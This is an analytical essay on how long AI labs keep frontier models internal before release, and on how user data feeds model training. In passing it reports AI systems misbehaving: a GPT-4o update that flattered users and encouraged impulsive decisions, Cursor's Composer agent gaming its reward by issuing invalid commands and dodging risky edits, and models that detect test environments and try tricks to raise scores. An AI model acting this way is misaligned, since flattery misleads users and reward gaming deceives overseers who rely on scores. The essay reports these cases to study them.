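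Customers could buy a Mythos model by 9 November at the latest, if Mythos 5.2 is as widely available as Rojas describes. Counting from the March poll, the release gap was at most about eight months, or somewhat longer if staff had the model before then. The wait for a comparable product may have been much shorter, because Anthropic was already selling its Fable models in the third quarter and some of them may have been as good as Mythos Preview.

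Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, when it restricted its most powerful model to about 50 organisations. This is the strongest sign so far that a lab can sell older models and grow very fast while its staff use something better. Anthropic could presumably do this because rivals sold nothing clearly better than what its customers could already buy. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, once rivals had caught up. The lead-time model predicts roughly this, but some of the models Anthropic did release were also unpopular, so withholding its best model can't account for the whole slowdown.

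OpenAI has done the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that both Mythos and GPT-6 Astra were used inside their labs before they were available to the public, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not publicly deployed.

OpenAI's mathematics results suggest that it has a more capable model than the ones it sells. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes six papers dated 4 December in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The model may be too new to sell, or OpenAI may be saving it for research. Outsiders have no good way to tell which.

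Labs can also share an unreleased model with a single outside company. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, with a research system that ran on a non-public Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the proof came on the third day of a run. If the model was an early copy of one that Anthropic launched on 9 November, the gap between private use and release may have been only a few weeks; otherwise, customers may still not have access to it.

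| Model | Earliest known use | Estimated release gap | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | At least six months before its launch in March 2023 | Six months or more | Safety |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, by Anthropic's staff | About a month to the first outside users, and up to about eight months to general sale of a Mythos model | Safety |
| Anthropic model at Physical Superintelligence | Early November 2026 | Unknown, possibly a few weeks | Unclear |
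| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 4 December 2026 | Not yet on sale | Unclear |
| Anthropic models caught by its release pause | By 30 November 2026 | Not yet on sale | Safety |

No lab in the table gave competitive advantage as its reason for delaying a release, but a lab would be unlikely to advertise that motive. A lab can use the model privately during the delay whether the reason is safety or advantage, so the stated reason makes little difference to how far research can get ahead of the models on sale.

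The ten researchers who expected secrecy have been partly right so far. Anthropic did what they predicted with Mythos Preview for a few months. But labs also sell many models that speed up AI research, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic's engineers have used to write code. Among the gaps between internal use and release that have a known end, none is much longer than eight months.

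The mathematics results also show why labs' best internal models tend not to stay completely hidden. Labs like to publish what their models can do, and several people mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting to Field and colleagues. Outsiders can learn from a proof that a lab has a remarkable model, but they learn much less about how fast that model is improving the next one.

### Anthropic's pause and the 14-day wait

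On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted an explicit policy, at least for a time, of keeping a gap between its products and its internal models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei did not say when the pause would end.

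Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. A safety delay that applies to staff as well as customers gives the lab less of a private advantage. The six-week delay to training Anthropic's next model, from November to January, doesn't widen the release gap, because it delays the model for staff and customers alike.

Amodei describes the delays as costly and writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Investors didn't seem to mind this time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that day, adding nearly $100 billion to the company's value. This is weak evidence that investors will willingly pay for models that aren't on sale, because the shares had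 swung by far more on their first day of trading. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and some investors may have bought shares for that reason.

The rumours had some basis. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They kept the methods secret and told the American government first. Customers could not have discovered this by using the products on sale.

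Anthropic's other new commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

In the lead-time model, a wait of $w$ months cuts the time a lab can use a model privately for capabilities research from $h$ months to $h - w$. A lab that holds a model back for three months would still have about two and a half months of private use with a 14-day wait, one month with a 60-day wait, and none with a 90-day wait. If it held the model back for nine months, it would still have six months with a 90-day wait.

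*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much each step would slow progress. The estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
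| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The same model puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

Each wait delays a new model's work and everything built with its help, so the waits add up. The total is still small if there are few models to come. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In the optimistic case Häggström supposes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of greatest danger, so the waits would total 84 days.

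Government rules could widen or close the release gap. If a law let officials block only the sale of dangerous models, every lab would have to hold back its best systems, and none would lose customers to a rival that released sooner. Revenue from older models would keep paying for research on better ones, and competition would no longer limit the gap to a few months. Amodei's proposal avoids this by letting the government block internal training and use as well.

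Apollo Research, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that self-improvement driven by a lab's internal models could become hard for people to understand, audit or control, and that the rules for internal use probably have gaps that would let this happen. The report predates the 2026 cases, so it describes what labs could do and is not evidence of how long they actually keep models to themselves.

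Outside inspectors could notice if a lab was using a model internally that was a year ahead of anything on sale. Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture much the same access to its models as its own employees have, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to do this. Investors and customers would learn about such a model only if the inspectors were free to publish what they found.

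## What labs learn from users besides earning money

A lab that keeps its best model to itself loses sales and the chance to learn from customers where the model fails. Deployment data is everything a lab learns from customers' use of its models, including their requests, their corrections and whether the finished work succeeded. If models can't improve without this data, research depends on the spread of AI even at a lab with unlimited money.

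### How use becomes training material

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the product can log the request, the surrounding code and the agent's change. It can also record whether the programmer keeps the change, rewrites half of it or types an annoyed reply. A week later, it can check whether the change is still in the program. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, says it may collect similar data from Copilot users, including file names and how people move around a project.

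The lab can turn these records into rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A change the programmer keeps might score 1 and a rejected one −1. If the programmer rewrote the change, the lab can train the model to imitate the better version.

When many users run into the same failure, engineers can also turn it into a test. For example, if the model failed to fix a bug, they might copy the program with the bug and add an automatic check that the bug is gone. The lab can then run the test on every later model without involving the users again.

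### A code editor that trains on its users' choices

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The feature runs at every keystroke and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

They explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

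$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the user is more than 25 per cent likely to accept it. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible later suggestions. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects users' reactions, trains on them and releases the next. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

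The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. So the model mostly learned when to show nothing. This is hard to learn without users because it depends on what they want, but it is little evidence that the model got better at programming.

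Cursor later used the same approach on Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects billions of tokens from user interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. In a trial on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These are small gains for a model that had already learned mainly in simulated coding environments. Cursor still wants the live data because, according to Jackson and colleagues, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

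### The argument that skill needs real problems

Tom Reed makes a much larger claim about deployment data in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026). Reed argues that AI systems could automate all AI research and still not quickly become superintelligent in other fields. The argument has five steps:

1. Models become good at the things they practise.
2. Labs lack the data that would let models practise most jobs.
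3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because a lab can't judge success at work it doesn't understand, and because some facts, such as what buyers will choose, don't exist until somebody offers them the product.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

Programming is an exception because people have posted the work itself online, as code, while for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. To show how much labs depend on existing code, Reed guesses that building today's coding models would take tens of billions of hours of human labour if the internet had never existed.

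Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An isolated lab would keep raising its models' test scores without knowing whether they could do the real work. Reed cites the example of SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepted.

Reed's third step is too strong. People learn most jobs from explanations followed by fairly little practice. A model that learned as efficiently would still need contact with real work, but much less than today's models do. Reed replies that a lab couldn't develop such a learning method without varied real problems to test it on. But a company with thousands of employees already has many such problems in its accounts, contracts, hiring and sales.

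Cunningham and colleagues also leave the question open. They list a shortage of good data as one thing that could slow progress, but cite research suggesting that most algorithmic advances help models learn more from the data they have.

Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer in coding, and in some legal, marketing and communications work. This is a large concession, because coding is central to the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Even if Reed is right about everything else, the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms could advance quickly inside a lab while broader ones lagged until the AI was used in the wider economy.

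### Copies that pool what they learn

Dwarkesh Patel thinks wide use of AI could itself cause a sudden jump in ability. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, points out that an employee improves over months on the job, while a language model loses most of what it learned when a session ends. If models were capable of continual learning, as employees are, copies could do different jobs across the economy and combine what each had learned, so that one model would in effect practise every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it might need no further improvement in algorithms.

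Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected the change to be gradual. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and that rivals would soon copy each partial success. Earlier predictions that user data would give one lab a lasting lead had not come true.

Others expect continual learning sooner. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it looks, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

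Patel also argues that AI has spread slowly because it isn't yet good enough, and that firms would quickly adopt models that learned like people. Combined with Reed's argument, this suggests a circular problem, because models need to do a job to become good at it, but firms want them to be good at it first. Programming avoided this problem because a bad suggestion wastes only a second or two of a programmer's time. A bad suggestion in an operating theatre can do far more harm, so deployment data is hardest to get where mistakes are most harmful.

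If continual learning works, delaying a model's release will put a lab at a greater disadvantage. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic used internally from February 2026 and released to the public in June. With continual learning, a rival's worse model released in February would have had four months to learn from users.

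### Buying the data

Labs already pay people to stand in for their own users. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to write problems for AI models and grade their answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from AI model companies, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Those companies paid Mercor about $560 million, equal to 6 per cent of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the same months.

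About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) puts the advertised rate for attorneys at $400 an hour. If every contractor earned that much, the contractors' share of revenue would have paid for about a million hours of work, or roughly 1,000 people working full-time for six months. Many experts are paid less, so the actual number of hours is probably higher.

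Labs also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent can practise a task and receive a score. Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes them (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). According to Reed, an engineer at Mechanize, another supplier, spends about a week on each environment to correct one failure in a leading model. If that week cost $10,000, a lab could get 100,000 environments for $1 billion. A large lab could afford this, but it would still have to know which failures were worth correcting, and it finds many of them by watching users.

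Labs can also buy records of other companies' users. In China, a single record of how a person used an AI product can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150–440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Ten thousand of the simpler records would cost at most about $4.4 million. Labs have become choosier, though, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was messy.

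Some records come from firms that never used AI much. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) discusses a technology company's plan to buy a large airline's business records, including years of internal messages. The news report it links to names the companies as Google and Spirit Airlines and gives the price as $10 million. A lab could learn from such an archive how people did their jobs, but not how they would react to an AI agent doing them.

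Mercor's chief executive, Foody, thinks outside experts aren't enough. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that the clearest picture of valuable work "lives inside enterprises". Mercor has started selling to those enterprises, so Foody has an interest in saying this, but it is also an odd admission from a supplier of outside experts.

A lab's own staff are the cheapest substitute for outside users. Before training on customers' data, GitHub trained on records of Microsoft employees using Copilot, and found that programmers then accepted more of its suggestions in several programming languages. A lab can also run almost any number of AI agents as simulated users of its models, but an agent judging another agent's work may miss what would annoy a person.

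Reed also considers the possibility of a lab recreating parts of the economy for itself. It could build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. The lab would not need customers to adopt anything, but it would have to pay for the factories, and the work would take as long as it does anywhere else.

### Problems that a computer can check

For some kinds of work, a lab can make its own practice problems. For example, it can take a working program with automatic tests, delete one feature and ask an agent to rebuild it. If the tests pass, the agent receives a reward. The lab can repeat this with thousands of programs without involving users.

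Mathematics suits this method even better, because software can check every step of a formal proof. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts from January 2026, including one that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and the forecaster decided that this prediction had failed, though the case was less clear on a closer look. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

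These results show that AI can reach the top of a very difficult field with hardly any help from the wider economy. Reed could correctly answer that mathematicians had already supplied the problems and that a written proof, like code, is the work itself. But this means the need for real-world practice depends on the kind of work and has little to do with how hard it is.

AI has done worse on tasks where nobody can write a program that reliably checks the results, as with the rejected papers in Kapoor and colleagues' test of open-ended research. The agents could run the experiments, but a good paper also needs a research question worth asking, which no program can score.

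Even problems that seem checkable can be faulty. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of the software test, and that 59.4 per cent of 138 problems examined had serious faults. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and will then try tricks to raise its score.

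### Ratings that rewarded flattery

Real users can mislead a lab too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked helpful, but together they probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

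More users wouldn't have solved this problem. If people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a hundred million ratings contain the same bias as a hundred thousand. But the release did reveal something OpenAI's own tests had missed, and the company has since added tests for flattery.

Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed and fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in a live product because users who need working code complain.

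### The customers who pay most share least

The labs' terms generally let them train on an individual's data unless that person opts out, but exclude business data by default. The table is based on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

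| Company | May train on, unless the user opts out | Excluded by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal use of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, and use through other firms' software |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those plans | Business, government and education plans, and use through other firms' software |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, since 24 April 2026 | Copilot Business and Enterprise |

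Anthropic used to train only on the chats of consumers who had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the company switched to an opt-out default in 2025 and now keeps data for five years instead of 30 days if the user allows training.

About 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who spend at least $100,000 a year, nearly all of them presumably on business terms. So the customers who pay for most of its research contribute little of its training data. A lab's money and its data can therefore come from different users. OpenAI's huge free audience, for example, supplies data but not much money. Anthropic's success with businesses is some evidence that a lab can build good products for them without training on most of their sessions. The lab can still learn from what those customers report, and from individual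 programmers who use Claude Code.

Many firms are becoming more careful with AI models. They fear losing control of their intellectual property, according to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. In November 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers of its Mythos and Fable models keep prompts and answers on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). Brown points out that even anonymised repair records could teach an AI system which early warning signs a manufacturer had learned to look for.

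Other firms may be giving data away without realizing it. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) describes standard software contracts that let vendors train on customers' source code, legal documents and financial records. Patel expects labs to bargain more openly by charging less to firms that allow training and withholding the best models from firms that refuse.

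### How many users a lab needs

A lab can learn a lot from a few thousand people. Suppose that programmers keep half of an agent's edits, and a new version raises that by 2.28 per cent, as in Cursor's trial, to 51.14 per cent. To be reasonably sure that the improvement is real, the lab wants the difference $d$ between the two versions to be twice its standard error. If $p$ is the share of edits that programmers keep, the number of edits needed with each version is about

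$$n = \frac{8p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.0114$, that is about 15,400 edits. A thousand programmers could supply them in a day by making about 15 each. (The lab would need somewhat more in practice, because one programmer's edits tend to resemble each other.)

Training takes more data than testing. If one of Composer's training cycles used 5 billion tokens, and an agent used 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a day, the cycle would need 10,000 such tasks. Three thousand employees who each handed over one task a day could supply them in less than four days.

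Patel expects the benefit of extra users to shrink. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site agreed about consulting but thought other jobs have a wider range of rare cases.

AI agents may encounter even rare situations without being deployed in large numbers. If a thousand agents in one occupation each did ten tasks a day for 250 working days, they would complete 2.5 million tasks in a year and have a 95 per cent chance of meeting any given situation that comes up once in 830,000 tasks. Putting a thousand agents into each of the roughly 800 occupations in American statistics would take 800,000 agents, very few compared with the world's workforce. But they would have to reach every kind of work, including the kinds that adopt AI last.

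Deployment data and revenue therefore depend on diffusion in different ways. A lab can fund its research with revenue from programmers, but to teach its models how to run a hospital ward, it needs data from real wards. A few willing hospitals might be enough, and a rich lab could pay them to take part.

Spending more money can't shorten the time each lesson takes by much. The table shows how many times a year a lab could release a model, see the result and train on it, if it waited for each result before starting again.

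| Result the lab waits for | Time per round | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab | 2 hours | about 4,400 |
| Reactions to Composer's edits | 5 hours | about 1,750 |
| A project that takes a week | 1 week | 52 |
| A company's quarterly results | 3 months | 4 |
| A three-year drug trial | 3 years | one every three years |

More users give the lab more information in each round, but they don't shorten the round. Jackson and colleagues already expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks, though it should be clearer because users will be judging finished work. Reed's argument is most convincing here. A lab could shorten the wait by training on early signs of success, such as a drug's effect on a blood test, but it would then be training for a substitute for the real goal, and Goodhart's law would apply again.
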